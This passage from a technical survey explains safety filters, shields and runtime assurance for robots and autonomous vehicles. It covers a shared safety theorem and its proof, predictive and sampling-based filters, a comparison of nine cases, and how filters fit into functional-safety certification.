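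Continuing to drive can also be the wrong choice when nobody has been hit. Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, effective 11 November 2026. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and the state cited "recurring incursions" into such zones. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and it temporarily restricted its freeway service in other markets.

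After the freeway ban and the San Diego incident, local transport officials called for more local control over how driverless cars operate, as Murga reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). Restricting where the cars may drive can reduce how often they face situations where neither stopping nor continuing is safe. On a freeway, for example, a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind at high speed, while one that keeps going may drive into a work zone.

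## How safety filters, shields and runtime assurance relate

Engineers in several fields have independently built systems that monitor a controller and override it, so the idea has many names. Hobbs and colleagues list sandboxing, emergency braking, conflict resolution and active safety among them. Robotics researchers mostly use "runtime assurance", "shield" and "safety filter".

### Where the names come from

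*Runtime assurance*, the aerospace term, covers both the Simplex architecture, which switches fully to a backup, and filters that adjust commands gradually. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers from reversionary ones. A recovery controller, such as the one in Auto GCAS, handles an emergency and returns control as soon as possible. A reversionary controller takes over for the rest of the task, usually with lower performance. For example, if an experimental autopilot malfunctions, the aircraft might fly home on a simple, verified one.

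The term *shield* comes from formal methods. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) describes how to generate a component that corrects the outputs of a reactive system (one that continually responds to inputs), and tests the method on two hardware designs. The paper argues that a complex system usually has only a few critical properties, which are fairly easy to specify. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning two years later.

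*Safety filter* is the usual term in control engineering. Wabersich and colleagues describe three lines of research behind these filters that developed largely independently over two decades: reachability analysis, control barrier functions and predictive control.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) tries to distinguish the three terms. It defines a shield as rejecting or replacing an unsafe command, a safety filter as changing the command as little as possible, and runtime assurance as switching to a trusted backup when the system leaves its operating envelope. In practice, the meanings overlap. Hobbs and colleagues count gradual adjustment as runtime assurance, and mention that reinforcement learning researchers often call the same mechanism a shield. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), "supervisor" is also ambiguous,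 because in research on large AI models it often means a second model that criticises the first and has no safety certificate.

The name therefore doesn't show how a system intervenes or what its developers have proved. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against using the same safety label for a proof about an abstraction, a proof for bounded disturbances and a series of hardware tests.

### A theorem about all of them

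Hsu and colleagues show that filters from these traditions can rely on the same proof. Let π be the fallback policy, and let S be the set of states from which π keeps the robot safe forever under any permitted disturbance.

A *monitor* assigns a number M(x, u) to each state x and command u. This number may be zero or more only if x is not a failure state and u leads to a state in S under every permitted disturbance.

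A *filter* replaces the task policy's command u with φ(x, u), which may be the same command. It must satisfy this condition:

if M(x, π(x)) ≥ 0, then M(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0 for every u

In other words, whenever the fallback's command passes the monitor, the command that the filter sends to the motors must pass as well. The theorem states that if the fallback's command passes in the starting state, the robot never fails, whatever the task policy does. The proof goes as follows:

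1. At the start, the fallback's command passes the monitor.
2. By the filter's condition, the command sent to the motors also passes.
3. By the definition of a monitor, the robot has not failed, and its next state is in S.
4. The fallback can keep the robot safe from there, so its command passes again and the argument repeats.

Step 4 needs slightly more than the two definitions provide. A monitor may reject safe commands, so it could reject the fallback's command in a state in S. The filter's condition would then not apply, and the filter could send any command. One solution is to use the fallback whenever the monitor rejects the task policy's command, because the fallback never takes the robot out of S.

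In a reachability filter, M(x, u) is the lowest value of V that any permitted disturbance could produce after command u. The fallback picks the command with the highest M. If M is zero or more, the next state is in the maximal safe set, where the fallback can keep the robot safe. The fallback's next command also passes, because V is zero or more only in states where some command keeps V at zero or more.

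In a barrier filter, M(x, u) is the smaller of h and dh/dt + αh. The fallback is the command that increases h fastest. The filter never has to compute this command, but the proof requires the command to satisfy the barrier condition throughout the safe set. In a control cycle of T seconds, h can lose at most a fraction αT of its value, so αT must be less than 1. With a 0.1 s cycle, the largest loss allowed is 10% if α is 1 per second, but 200% if α is 20 per second, which would let the robot cross the boundary. The proof neglects changes in dh/dt within a cycle.

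### Filters that plan ahead

Auto GCAS tests whether the aircraft is still safe by simulating a fixed recovery manoeuvre. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) applies a similar check to learned policies. *Model predictive shielding* simulates the learned policy's command for one step and then the backup policy for up to N steps. The command passes if the simulated path avoids failure and ends in the backup set.

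Bastani's backup combines a recovery policy, which tries to bring the robot to rest, with an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. For a running robot, the recovery policy would slow it down and the equilibrium policy would keep it standing. The learned policy can take over again as soon as its commands pass the safety check, so the robot rarely has to stop completely. Some resting states are unstable, such as that of a balanced pole, which falls at the slightest disturbance. In these states the equilibrium policy has to correct small deviations, and Bastani computes a region in which it provably succeeds.

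As in other implicit filters, the recovery policy can be an unverified neural network. A poor policy causes more interventions, but it doesn't cause crashes if the simulation is accurate. If the computer runs out of time to check a command, it can reject the command, because the previous cycle already confirmed that the recovery policy works from the current state.

This guarantee requires exact knowledge of the dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data and checks whether the backup can recover the robot given the uncertainty in the predictions. Its guarantee holds only with high probability. Running the check at every step takes up most of the training time.

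A *predictive safety filter* has no fixed backup policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, let the computer search for a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} in every control cycle:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_task‖, subject to: no predicted state is a failure, every command is within the robot's limits, and the plan ends in a known safe set

If an acceptable plan begins with the task policy's command, the robot carries out that command unchanged. Otherwise, it carries out the closest command that does begin an acceptable plan. If the computer finds no acceptable plan, the robot completes the last one the computer found.

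This filter fits the theorem if the monitor checks whether an acceptable plan begins with the command, and the fallback is the rest of that plan. After each step, the rest of the plan still leads to the known safe set, so the robot always has a fallback.

A plan that is too short can cause false alarms. Suppose the robot in the wall example must end each plan at a standstill. Full braking slows it by only 1 m/s in half a second, so a half-second plan would limit it to about 1 m/s, even with 100 m of clear floor ahead. A two-second plan would allow about 4 m/s.

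Wabersich and Zeilinger also describe a version for uncertain models, which tightens the limits along the plan as the predictions become less certain. But in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they point out that even small deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that tolerates violations and therefore always has a solution. It guides the robot back towards states where the original problem can be solved. This helps if the robot has crossed a safety margin, but it can't undo a collision.

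### Limiting false alarms as well as misses

The monitor's condition requires every command that passes to be safe, but it doesn't limit false alarms, in which the monitor rejects a safe command. A filter that rejects everything except braking satisfies the theorem, even though a robot that starts at rest would never move.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) presents a filter intended to limit both. The filter simulates the task policy's command, then draws N random sequences of later commands. If at least one sequence is safe, the filter passes the command and stores the safest sequence as its fallback. If none is safe, the robot follows the sequence stored earlier.

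When the filter intervenes, there should be few safe sequences to find. Park and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the sequences the filter could have drawn are safe, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 757. If more than 10% of the sequences were safe, the chance of drawing 757 unsafe ones in a row at random would be less than 0.9⁷⁵⁷, or about 10⁻³⁵. By this calculation, 350 draws would be enough to bring the chance below β.

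The bound depends on how the filter draws its sequences. If the only escape is a sharp turn that the filter almost never draws, it can intervene needlessly and still meet the bound. The researchers compared two ways of drawing sequences for a simulated robot among obstacles, one that concentrated on a single type of manoeuvre and one that explored several. With 757 draws, the filter intervened at 5,730 grid positions with the first method and at 4,672 with the second. Since the filter passes a command only after finding a safe sequence, at least 1,058 of the interventions with the first method were false alarms, yet the filter met the bound with both methods. Ten times as many draws reduced interventions with the second method by less than 3%.

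Park and colleagues also tested the filter at a simulated road junction, with 100 runs for each number of vehicles. With five vehicles, 15 runs ended in a collision without the filter and none did with it. The filter intervened in 38 runs, so 23 of those would not have ended in a collision without it. The researchers acknowledge that their bound is not an absolute measure of how restrictive a filter is.

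### Nine cases compared

The theorem also holds only for the stated dynamics, disturbances and failure set. The filter that overestimated the robot's brakes can satisfy the theorem in its own model. Engineers can make the assumptions safer by allowing for more disturbances. Hsu and colleagues mention an extreme model in which any state can follow any other. This model is never wrong, but its monitor would reject every command.

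The theorem can cover incomplete perception if x describes what the robot knows rather than where everything is. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in an unmapped building that treats every unseen area as a possible obstacle. If it can see 1.5 m of free floor and brakes at 2 m/s², it can travel at up to about 2.4 m/s. The proof holds only if the obstacles don't move, so it doesn't cover a person who steps out from behind a corner.

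The nine cases show how such assumptions can fail, and how researchers found out.

| Case | Who or what judges | What they judge | Intervention | Error | Measure of objective safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised cars | A person | Whether the car can still turn away | Removes the obstacle | Model error, such as underestimating how sharply the car turns | Known dynamics and obstacle detections in the simulator |
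| Drones that learn from stops | A warning system | Whether the state resembles earlier stops or crashes | Switches to a recorded safe flight | Approximation error where examples were lacking | Simulated collisions |
| F-16 with Auto GCAS | An onboard computer | Whether a 5 g pull-up would clear the ground | Switches to the pull-up | Approximation error, because a harder pull might work later | Time left before a recovery would scrape the ground |
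| Quadrotor in wind | A filter with an estimated disturbance bound | Whether the drone can stay off the floor | Switches to the safest command | Model error when a fan started | Impacts with the floor |
| Shielded learners | A shield with a coarse model | Whether every possible outcome is safe | Blocks or replaces the action | Model error if the coarse model is wrong, which the original tests did not cover | Rule violations in the simulator |
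| Arm with a bag of sweets | A latent filter | Whether a spill is avoidable | Switches to a learned fallback | Model error with stiffer bags | Observed spills, and an exact computation for a simulated car |
| Ball in a maze | A classifier that receives a latent | Whether the next pushes cause a collision | Brakes | Perception error, because the encoder omitted the block | Collisions in the simulator |
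| Battery recycling | A geometric check | Whether the object is too close to the terminals | Retreats, in the best version | Specification error in the monitor that only detected contact | Exact distances in the simulator |
| Cruise car | Collision-response software | Where the impact was and whether to pull over | Pulled over | Perception error about where the pedestrian was | Exponent's reconstruction |

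Several of these measures record only whether a failure occurred. They can reveal a miss, but they can't show whether an intervention was necessary.

### Differences that matter in practice

Filters differ in the rules they can enforce. Control engineers usually describe failure as a set of states, while a shield can enforce rules about sequences of events, such as the three-step limit on the hot floor. An engineer can turn such a rule into a set of failure states by adding a counter to the robot's state, as the shield's automaton does. But a shield needs a finite list of states, so an engineer has to divide continuous quantities such as position and speed into intervals.

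*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) extends shields to limits on how fast a quantity changes, which control engineers commonly enforce with barrier functions. The shield compares the current value with a few earlier ones, so it needs only a small memory. It allows as many actions as possible, but again only relative to the chosen abstraction.

Engineers also have to choose when to check for safety. A shield or a reachability filter can do most of its computation before the robot starts. Bastani points out that this becomes impractical for a robot that must handle unfamiliar surroundings, because the state must then include every obstacle's position. Ten obstacles on a floor add 20 coordinates, and with only ten possible values for each, the computation must cover 10²⁰ times as many states. Checking during operation avoids this because the obstacles are already in known places and the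 computer starts from a single state. But each check must finish within one control cycle, which is hard to guarantee for a predictive filter that solves a complicated optimisation problem.

A switching filter brakes later and harder than a barrier filter, as in the wall example, but not every filter that adjusts commands brakes gradually. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, simulated a vehicle that approaches an obstacle while its controller never brakes. Their predictive filter adjusts commands but behaved almost like a switching filter, because it minimises the change to the present command and so delays braking as long as possible.

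### What a filter can contribute to certification

Hess and colleagues examined how filters fit into industrial standards for *functional safety*, such as IEC 61508 for electronic systems in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. These standards require developers to show that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level. Testing alone may not be a practical way to show this, because an automated car might need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, according to estimates that Hess and colleagues cite.

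They express the rate of severe harm as a product of four factors:

rate of hazardous behaviour × probability that it becomes critical × probability that nobody can control the event × probability of severe harm

A filter mainly reduces the third factor. Suppose a robot behaves hazardously once in 1,000 hours, one in ten of these events becomes critical, one in five critical events is uncontrollable, and half of those cause severe harm. Severe harm then occurs once in 100,000 hours. If a filter reduces the uncontrollable share to one in 100, the rate falls to once in 2 million hours.

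In theory, a filter could reduce the third factor to zero. Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation, because it requires complete knowledge of the possible disturbances and accurate measurements. The calculation must also include harm that the filter itself causes, as the Cruise crash shows.

Several newer standards and technical reports on AI recommend monitoring learned components and keeping a conventional backup, which matches the structure of a safety filter. A filter also gives assessors an explicit safe set and a proof to examine, which a neural network does not. But the developers still have to define the operating conditions, identify the hazards and explain why their list is complete. In the battery example, even a certified contact monitor would not have prevented the short circuits.

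Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof might cover a class of similar situations. They say nobody has yet measured this saving against established procedures. For a complicated robot, certifying the safe set may take as much work as validating the original controller.

Engineers also have to verify the filter itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which engineers verify each component separately and state what it requires from the others. In the wall example, the distance sensor might guarantee an error of at most 0.3 m. Engineers can then assume this limit when they verify the monitor, and have it intervene at a reading of 1.3 m so that the robot always has at least the 1 m it needs to stop. If dirt on the lens increases the error to 0.5 m, the proof about the monitor no longer applies to the robot, even though the proof is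 still correct.
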